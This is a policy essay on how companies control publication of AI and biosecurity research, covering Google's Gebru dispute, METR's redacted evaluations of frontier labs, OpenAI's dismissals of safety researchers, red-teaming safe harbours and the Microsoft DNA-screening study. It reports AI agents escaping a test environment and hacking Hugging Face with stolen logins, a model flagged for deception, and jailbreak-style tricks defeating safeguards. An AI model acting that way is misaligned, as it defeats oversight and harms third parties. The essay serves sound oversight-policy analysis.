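A company has the most direct control over publication when its own employees are co-authors. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with other Google staff and two linguists at the University of Washington, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They warned about the energy costs of large language models, the biases these models learn from internet text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent output for understanding. They submitted the paper to an academic conference that autumn.

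In November Google told the employees who had co-written the paper to withdraw it or take their names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would discuss a date for leaving. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, gave the company's explanation. He said the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He said reviewers then judged that it fell below the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that its reviewers normally checked for confidential information, not for missing literature.

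Bak-Coleman and colleagues follow Gebru's account and write that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work, but the paper had not yet been published. If all the authors had worked for Google, they could have withdrawn it quietly, and the public might never have heard of it.

Dean's criticism may have been fair, since many papers overlook relevant work. But judging that is the job of conference referees, and Google had a conflict of interest because it was building its business on the kind of model the paper criticised. Boots had the same conflict when it judged the science of the Synthroid study.

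"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021 with four named authors. Its acknowledgements state that seven people had done the work and that an employer had required some of them to remove their names. The University of Washington authors had no obligations to Google, so the company could remove its staff from the paper but could not stop its publication. They could proceed partly because the paper reviewed existing work. If they had depended on data or models inside Google, losing their Google colleagues could have ended the project.

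The bug-finding project could face this problem too if one of the company's engineers helped train the model and is a co-author. The university's contract lets the group post its paper on 1 April if the company has not objected, but the engineer may still need a separate approval from the company, with no deadline. The group can then wait or publish without naming the engineer, which is unfair to the engineer and misleads readers. To avoid this, the contract should require the company to decide within the same 30 days whether its employees can be named as authors.

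### Longer delays at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Those papers introduced the design behind almost all current language models. These accounts weaken the argument by Bergemann and colleagues that companies see little competitive value in methods alone.

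Former staff also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than rivals' or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the problem.

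If that is right, DeepMind already had a safety delay for one kind of hazardous result, which ended once the affected company had had a chance to fix the problem. The six-month wait instead protected Google's lead over its competitors. An outside author might find it hard to tell which delay applied to a joint paper, since in both cases they would first hear from a Google colleague that approval had not come through. Six months is about twice the longest patent delay that most university contracts allow.

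Some DeepMind employees protested against a further restriction in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that their contracts contain a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Google replied that it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new recruits, but staff also want it to amend the older agreements. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) describes the frustration of employees in London with what it calls a legally binding censorship regime. One anonymous employee told the Washington Post that disclosures by staff are often the only way people learn about harms, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026).

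It is unclear whether Google could enforce the ban. British law overrides contract terms that would prevent a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but an ordinary research paper may not qualify as one. A professor who joined DeepMind part-time on the old terms might have to consider whether a critical paper written at the university broke a company contract that the university might never have seen.

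### Industry's share of AI research

These restrictions could affect a large part of the field. In a 2023 article in Science, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. The 38% figure is now six years old and covers only authorship. Companies dominate the building of large models far more than the writing of papers. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024.

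Funding is harder to count because researchers do not always report it. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched a large publication database and found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from Meta. The comparison is rough, since some recipients may have published nothing from the funded work and the database may miss some acknowledgements. But most researchers write several papers, so the number would probably be much higher if they always reported their funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute the missing disclosures more to lax norms than to deliberate concealment. They also found authors who disclosed company money but declared no competing interest.

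A safety clause in sponsored research agreements would miss a good deal of company-linked research. It would not cover a professor using a company's free credits, a student on a company fellowship or a researcher who works part-time for a company unless the university applied the same duty through its own policies.

### When a company's model makes the discovery

In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper refuting two standard assumptions, one about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about how fast it can find the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

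This result did not need a safety review. The running time for the first problem falls from roughly the square of the list's length to the length raised to the power 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. But a similar model could find a fast attack on widely used encryption, and someone would then have to decide what to release and when.

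At first only the company would know about the attack, so it alone could decide whether to warn the people who maintain the affected software, keep the attack secret or publish it for the prestige. No university contract would apply until the company brought in outside mathematicians to check the work.

Suppose a company shared a proof produced by its model with university mathematicians under Ohio State's template, and they improved it. If the company marked the original proof confidential, it could have the proof removed from any paper. The mathematicians could publish their own improvements, but these would make little sense without the original proof. The distinction between results and confidential information normally protects publication, but here it would give the company something close to a veto.

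The company might also want to announce the attack within a week. If the professors thought that reckless, the template would give them no right to delay the announcement. They could take their names off the paper, as Google's staff had to do in 2020, but this would not protect anyone who relied on the encryption.

The answer would be different if the professors had found the attack themselves with a commercially available model, because providers' terms commonly give customers the rights to the output. The professors would then decide on publication, subject to any ban on harmful use. A contract for work with a company's unreleased models needs to settle in advance whether the output counts as a project result or as the company's confidential information, and to let either side ask for a safety delay.

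## Publication terms for outside evaluators of AI models

Some outside groups already examine companies' unreleased models for dangerous abilities or signs that a model might escape its developer's control. Nearly everything they learn belongs to the company, so their agreements usually let the company review a report before publication. The company decides how much evidence they can publish about hazards in its own work, whereas in a safety review under a university contract, the sponsor would look for hazards in the researchers' work.

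### Who gets to publish

Individual academics who test models for a company tend to have the least freedom to publish. When OpenAI recruited experts in 2023 for its Red Teaming Network to probe its models for harmful behaviour, it warned that many projects would involve non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their other research.

Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic itself disclosed this unflattering finding in the technical document it published with the finished model, where it said it had largely fixed the problem. The company therefore chose when the finding became public and what explanation appeared with it.

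The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and can publish its own findings. In May 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it released test results for five models, which showed that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of all five. It identified the models only by colour and did not name their developers.

Among outside evaluators, METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has described its publication terms in the most detail. When it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, a right that most universities would refuse to give a sponsor.

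### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR assessed the internal AI agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under terms described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company chose which non-public facts METR could use publicly. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response.

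Any company could leave the pilot without an announcement until it approved some of its information for release. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without outsiders knowing it had taken part. Four companies appear in the public report, but readers cannot tell whether any others dropped out. A public register of evaluations, like those for drug trials, would fix this.

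The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it felt fairly strongly about them, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Sometimes it dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. A careful editor might cut the same claims, but METR, unlike an editor, needs the companies' permission to evaluate them again.

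AI companies have less financial leverage over METR, which is funded by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a lot of free computing from developers. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. If METR offended a developer, it would lose access to the models, whereas a university that offends a sponsor can lose project funding.

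METR, which has its own secrecy duties, sorts information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. In August 2026 METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key to public models and that someone had later probed its systems, though it believed neither incident had exposed anything sensitive. Any panel that reviews hazardous papers would also become a target.

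### Declaring what is missing

Since 2025 Anthropic has published reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of the first report. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Readers still could not see the redacted text, but a reviewer with no stake in it had checked Anthropic's description of what it removed.

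An outside evaluator's review of redactions fails as a check if the company summarises its evidence instead of redacting it. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February 2026 report, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests of the models' research ability. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have withheld this evidence. It could still disagree in public, and METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse.

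California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, lets developers redact the safety documents it requires, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule covers developers' own documents, not reports by outside evaluators such as METR. A developer that publishes a summary with nothing blacked out would have no redaction to describe.

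Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) under much stricter terms. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. They disclosed this and said that Anthropic had cut nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

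Two weeks later METR published a larger assessment under a narrower company right, and Anthropic removed far more.

| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over the text | What METR could disclose about removals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Remove its non-public facts, or leave unannounced | Removals METR judged highly relevant | Some details went without a note |
| October review of Anthropic | Veto the review or remove any part | METR stated the terms and the outcome | Nothing removed |
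| November assessment of Anthropic | Remove any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed material, and whether findings depended on it | Most of the best evidence removed |

The difference probably comes from what METR had seen. The October review used only an internal version of one Anthropic report, while the November assessment drew on eleven weeks inside the company. The legal strength of a company's right may therefore be a poor predictor of how much information readers will lose.

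### What readers could check in November

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings a week after finishing, so Anthropic's check of the text cannot have delayed publication much.

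In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR stated at the top of the report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

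Outsiders can best check the part based on test scores. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also published estimates from other reasonable analyses, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers. A sceptic can dispute METR's analytical choices and test released models.

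The evidence for a lasting change of pace depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from released models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models rules out that reading, but nobody outside the company can rerun the tests on them.

The 80% figure is harder to check because it is METR's own judgment and rests partly on hidden evidence. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, the part most relevant to what happens next. The unredacted evidence is weaker than what METR relied on. It includes an informal emoji poll in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports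 that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR's access produced one finding that readers could not have got from Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

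METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who reads both the public and private versions of a document can correct a flattering summary without publishing the private version. This is a good reason to give reviewers the full text even when the public will never see it.

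### A safety reason that is also a commercial one

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It therefore planned to give METR's team access similar to an employee's and let METR publish its conclusions. Anthropic described the November redactions as removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

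Anthropic's chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, so keeping research methods from competitors may reduce risk, but it also protects the company's lead. Readers cannot tell the two motives apart, and Anthropic itself may not need to, because both lead to the same redactions. This is harder to police than the Synthroid case, in which the drug company's safety argument was that the study was wrong, because nobody disputes the accuracy of the material Anthropic removed.

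A committee of the British House of Commons has asked to see the redacted material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating others. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

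Byrne's distinction seems right. Competitors would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential, so the objection about accelerating them would apply only if the committee leaked it. MPs would need technical advisers to understand the material, and each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but the committee is a much smaller audience than the one the US government failed to organise for the bird flu papers.

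Giving the evidence to a few more trusted readers would not satisfy everyone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), which a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity before the November assessment, argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for opaque audits. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator cannot simply apply a standard and report a pass. Other researchers need the evidence to develop the standards. But publishing everything might end the access that the evidence depends on.

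### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel able to say. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the three denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

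OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

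Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something outside the agreed subject, and OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without repeating it. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell a serious breach from a conversation that embarrassed someone. OpenAI had invited METR in, which suggests it was open to some scrutiny, but it may still have disliked how much its staff volunteered.

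The researchers wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". METR can tell readers that a company removed a paragraph, but it can't report what a nervous employee never mentioned. An access agreement could reduce this problem by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator and naming someone who can quickly clear doubtful cases. Universities face the same problem when a company's engineers work on a joint project, because the publication clause covers the paper but not the conversations behind it.

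The law offers outside evaluators limited help. California's frontier AI act protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it does not include outside evaluators in that group.

### Safe harbours for researchers without an agreement

Most academics who study AI models have no evaluation agreement, and a company can close their accounts for breaking its terms of service. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities or another independent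 body approve researchers for access, so that the company could not quietly exclude its critics.

Later that year the US Copyright Office rejected a related request for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described mostly came from things other than that law, such as the companies' control over accounts. An exemption would not have restored a closed account.

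HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only the company's own systems. METR has proposed terms for outside investigations after an incident, including what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

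The most specific publication rule is in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety chapter Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories promise to give a number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing it or publishing the findings. Evaluators must meet conditions that include not deliberately endangering the public and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing them would materially increase a serious risk.

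These terms come closer than any university clause to a publication delay on safety grounds. They set a fixed period of about six weeks for every finding, which can be extended if the finding is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator sends a company a method for defeating many models' safeguards on 1 March 2027. The company has until about 12 April to repair its own model, and could ask for longer if other developers' models were still exposed. But the company is the first to judge whether an extension is needed, even though the finding may embarrass it, and the extension has no fixed limit. The terms also protect only evaluators the company has accepted, so a professor whose application it rejected would still work under the ordinary terms of service.

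## Restricted access to part of a paper: protein design and DNA screening

The EU code deals with a dangerous finding by delaying its publication. In October 2025 a group led from Microsoft took a different approach when it reported a flaw in the software that checks orders for custom-made DNA. The group published its paper in the journal Science but gave the most sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, which shares them only with researchers it has approved.

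### The flaw and the repair

A scientist who wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. Many suppliers first check the order with software that looks for similarities to known toxins and viruses. This screening is voluntary, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, tested whether proteins redesigned by AI could get past DNA screening software. They generated thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin, only on a computer, and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), to screen them. Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025) reports that up to 100% got through. Jake Beal's team at RTX BBN, the research arm of a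 defence company, makes its own screening software. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that it caught almost none of the 10,000 versions Beal ran through it.

The group then widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses, and compared the screening tools before and after their makers updated them. Some of the original tools flagged barely any of the variants that looked most likely to work. The updated tools caught about 97% of these on average.

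Those figures depend on computer predictions of which variants would work. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic and how severe the flaw was. A follow-up study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, investigated this using harmless proteins as stand-ins.

### Two weeks to repair, two years to publish

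Horvitz had prepared the ricin test for a workshop in October 2023. A White House biosecurity official who read the paper there told him that he probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz's group decided to use coordinated disclosure, as security researchers do for software flaws.

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening tools had a fix within a week or two. The wider testing took longer, and the group worked in confidence with suppliers, software makers and officials for ten months. In about July 2024 it informed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 member companies and organisations, and told members where to get the updated software. A preprint that omitted much of the detail followed in December 2024. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and colleagues, appeared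 in Science on 2 October 2025.

An ordinary university contract would have allowed enough time for the first repair but not the rest. A 90-day publication delay starting in October 2023 would have ended in January 2024, about six months before most suppliers heard of the flaw.

According to Wittmann, the group spent most of the two years deciding what to publish and how. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that other people could check the work and build defences, while others thought the possible consequences were so severe that the group should share nothing.

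Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz recalls that the reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. Redaction had failed in the bird flu dispute because nobody had a way to get the missing details to the people who needed them, so the authors had to design one.

Starting earlier would probably have saved time. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, a biosecurity research group, proposes that researchers consider whether a project might produce hazardous information while they are still writing the proposal, again within eight weeks of starting work, and once more at the end. Most projects would pass quickly, and an independent body would help judge the difficult ones. RAND designed the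 procedure for its own research, where no sponsor's contract limits the time for a decision.

### Who can see the restricted material

The nonprofit is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the paper, explained on the podcast that the restricted material comes in three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences. The second adds a record of which sequences the software caught, which would be more useful to someone trying to evade it. The third is the code.

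Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and forbids them to disclose it.

Alexanian said the rules aim to identify people who should not have the data and to give most others access. An applicant needs a legitimate reason and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives anyone it turns down a list of reasons, which they can dispute.

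Under the scheme, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and can pass the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft's summary gives no date for reviewing the restrictions and does not describe how to judge whether the risk has fallen. Some of the data may lose their sensitivity fairly soon. James Diggans, a co-author from Twist, said the design tools used in the study were two years old when the paper came out, and wanted someone to repeat the test every six months.

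Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, but does not appear to have announced the amount. More than a year after the paper came out, neither organization appears to have published the number of applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is lenient, strict or has had hardly any requests.

The paper's 12 authors came from Microsoft, IBBIS, Twist, IDT, RTX BBN, the research organisation Battelle, the screening company Aclid and the University of Birmingham, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Only the Birmingham author worked at a university. Most of the others worked for organisations that sell DNA, make screening software or promote its use, so they shared an interest in a fix that customers and governments would trust. A professor and a sponsor who disagreed about how dangerous a result was would find it harder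 to agree on what to restrict.

### Checking the results

Restricting data makes a paper harder to check. Readers can't repeat the study exactly from the published text, and the companies whose software it tested helped write the paper. Horvitz replies that the group wanted to prevent malicious readers from repeating the work, and that approved researchers can still repeat it.

The researchers also asked what each piece of information would add for someone who already had the public design tools, and in the Science version they restored much of what they had withheld from the preprint. Beal thought that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough, and that there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This test is sensible for AI research too, because it considers what publication adds to what an attacker could already do. It would also stop a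 sponsor from restricting a well-known technique just because it sounds alarming.

A referee doesn't always need access to every part of a paper. Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a model's code alone may be enough for judging a new modelling technique, while the trained weights are needed to use the model's full abilities. But if the code and training data are both public, a skilled person with enough computing power can build an equivalent model, so withholding the weights achieves much less.

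The duty not to disclose could prevent criticism as well as misuse. A researcher with access might find that an error in the restricted code made the updated software look better than it was. Microsoft's summary does not explain whether the researcher could publish that finding. Any university that copies the scheme should guarantee the right to report errors publicly, with hazardous details removed, because otherwise the people best able to find mistakes might not be allowed to report them.

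### Unequal access, costs and leaks

Access rules can also exclude legitimate researchers. An independent researcher or a scientist at a small institute abroad may find it harder to prove their identity and purpose than someone at a famous university. Alexanian's answer is that applicants can explain a missing affiliation. That helps only if the committee accepts such explanations, and outsiders cannot judge whether it does without figures on refusals. Rejected applicants can complain only to the organisation that rejected them, and IBBIS is not entirely independent of the study, since Alexanian co-wrote it and Microsoft pays for the scheme.

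Carter and Butchello also suggest widening access by letting people use a model through an online service without giving them a copy. The developer can then monitor use and keep safeguards in place, so it can be less strict about who gets access. This works better for a model than for a list of hazardous sequences, because anyone who sees the list has all of it.

Running such a service costs money, and academics get little credit towards promotion for maintaining one. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for new platforms where none exist. Their report comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit that set up IBBIS, so it is not disinterested. Still, few university groups could fund a permanent gatekeeper. A company sponsoring hazardous AI research could pay for one in the contract, as long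 as it had no say over who got access.

IBBIS cannot take back a file that an approved researcher has copied. A non-disclosure agreement lets it act against someone who leaks the file, but cannot make the contents secret again. Code that a group restricts this way may also be subject to US export rules. The main protection is that suppliers repaired their software before the paper appeared, so a leaked list of variants that evaded the old versions should be less useful against the updated ones.

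That protection depends on suppliers using screening software and installing the update. The checks are voluntary, which is a serious weakness given that Microsoft still called screening a critical control point in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). Alexanian also expects new design tools to produce proteins less like natural ones, which will be harder for the current approach to recognise.

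The industry has since tried to make private warnings more routine. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that screening flaws tend to affect many tools at once. A consortium that maintains a common definition of dangerous sequences now has agreements for sharing data about such flaws, and its members have already had to respond to a second study, on split toxins. A method that defeats many AI models' safeguards needs similar treatment. A contract that sent the finding only to the sponsor would protect the sponsor's model but leave users of competing models exposed.

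### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Another option is to leave the dangerous material out from the start and release everything else. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its collaborators at Nvidia, Stanford, Berkeley and UCSF took this approach in February 2025 with Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from a very wide range of organisms. The model can predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA sequences.

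Its training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. The makers released the weights, code and training data publicly. This approach needs no committee or endowment, and nobody has to judge who counts as a legitimate scientist. It also avoids the reproducibility problem, because anyone can examine what went into the model.

The table compares this with the Science paper and with two other arrangements that Carter and Butchello describe. AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, and GISAID is a database of genetic data on flu and other viruses.

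| Material | What anyone can get | What is restricted | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening study | The Science paper | Redesigned sequences, detection results and code | IBBIS's expert committee |
| AlphaFold 3 | Use of a version online | Weights, for academic and other non-commercial users | Google DeepMind |
| GISAID | No data without registering | Data, for users with an institutional email address who accept the terms | GISAID |
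| Evo 2 | Weights, code and training data | Nothing, but the training data omit some viruses | Nobody |

Evo 2's makers did more on safety than most developers. Only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The article also cites an investigation in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, classed 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source.

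In its developers' tests, Evo 2 did poorly on viruses absent from its training data. Researchers who later used Evo models to design phages, viruses that infect bacteria, also withheld data on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Live Science reports that they tested whether the models would independently find ways to make the phages dangerous to people, and the models did not.

These tests covered models whose developers were trying to keep them safe. Carter and Butchello warn that once a model is fully open, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. They would allow full release only for tools with very little potential for misuse.

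James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues tested this on Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). They modified a copy of the model, and it recovered some of the ability that the exclusion was meant to prevent. The recovery was limited, and in one test the modified model's predictions were only slightly better than random guessing. The exclusion therefore probably stops a casual user but gives less protection against someone with the skill and data to change the model. The ability may also be easier to restore in later models.

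If people can add back data that a developer left out of a model, it matters who has access to that data. In 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in Science that access to new pathogen data should depend on how much the data could increase a model's ability to cause harm. However, most viral sequences are already public, and restrictions on new ones could slow legitimate work. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposal would have worked early in the pandemic, when laboratories needed the virus's sequence immediately. Even a week's review of each request would have been a serious obstacle. Any such system would need a procedure for lifting restrictions quickly in an emergency and someone with the authority to use it.

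## A safety-review clause drafted and tested

None of the eight cases combined an independent reviewer, a firm deadline and a public record of what was held back. The table shows one arrangement from each.

| Case | What triggers review | Who reviews | Time limit | Can the reviewer block release? | Does the public learn of a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract (Ohio State) | Every paper, for confidential information and patents | The sponsor | 30 days, plus 60 for a patent | Only of its own information | Not required |
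| US export exemption | Any restriction on release that researchers accept | The sponsor, for patents and its own information | Patent delays must be temporary | A veto ends the exemption | Not required |
| Heart institute's clause (Stanford) | Preliminary findings that could mislead the public or harm the agency | A contracting officer | 45 days' notice, then 60 to decide a claim | Yes, unless the researcher sues | Not required |
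| Synthroid | Any release of the data | The company | None | Yes | Only once the press reported it |
| Bird flu papers | Officials refer a worrying paper | A federal advisory board | None | No, it gives advice | Yes |
| AI partnership (Oxford and EIT) | Every paper, for confidential information and patents | EIT | 25 days, then 90 for a patent | Only of its own information | Not in the published terms |
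| Outside evaluation (METR, November 2026) | Non-public company information | Anthropic | None published | Yes, for that information | Yes, METR reports that material is missing |
| DNA screening study | Details that could help someone evade the software | The authors, then IBBIS for access requests | None | IBBIS can refuse access to the data | Yes, but not the number of refusals |

The ordinary contracts have the firmest deadlines because the sponsor needs only enough time to file a patent. The two reviews that were mainly about danger to the public, of the bird flu papers and the DNA screening study, had no deadline and ended when the people involved agreed. A safety clause would have to set a firm deadline, as those contracts do, for a judgment about public danger that no sponsor makes.

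### The draft

The clause below is an original draft for discussion. No university or company is known to use it, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to a particular contract. It supplements the ordinary publication clause and does not change the sponsor's review for patents and confidential information.

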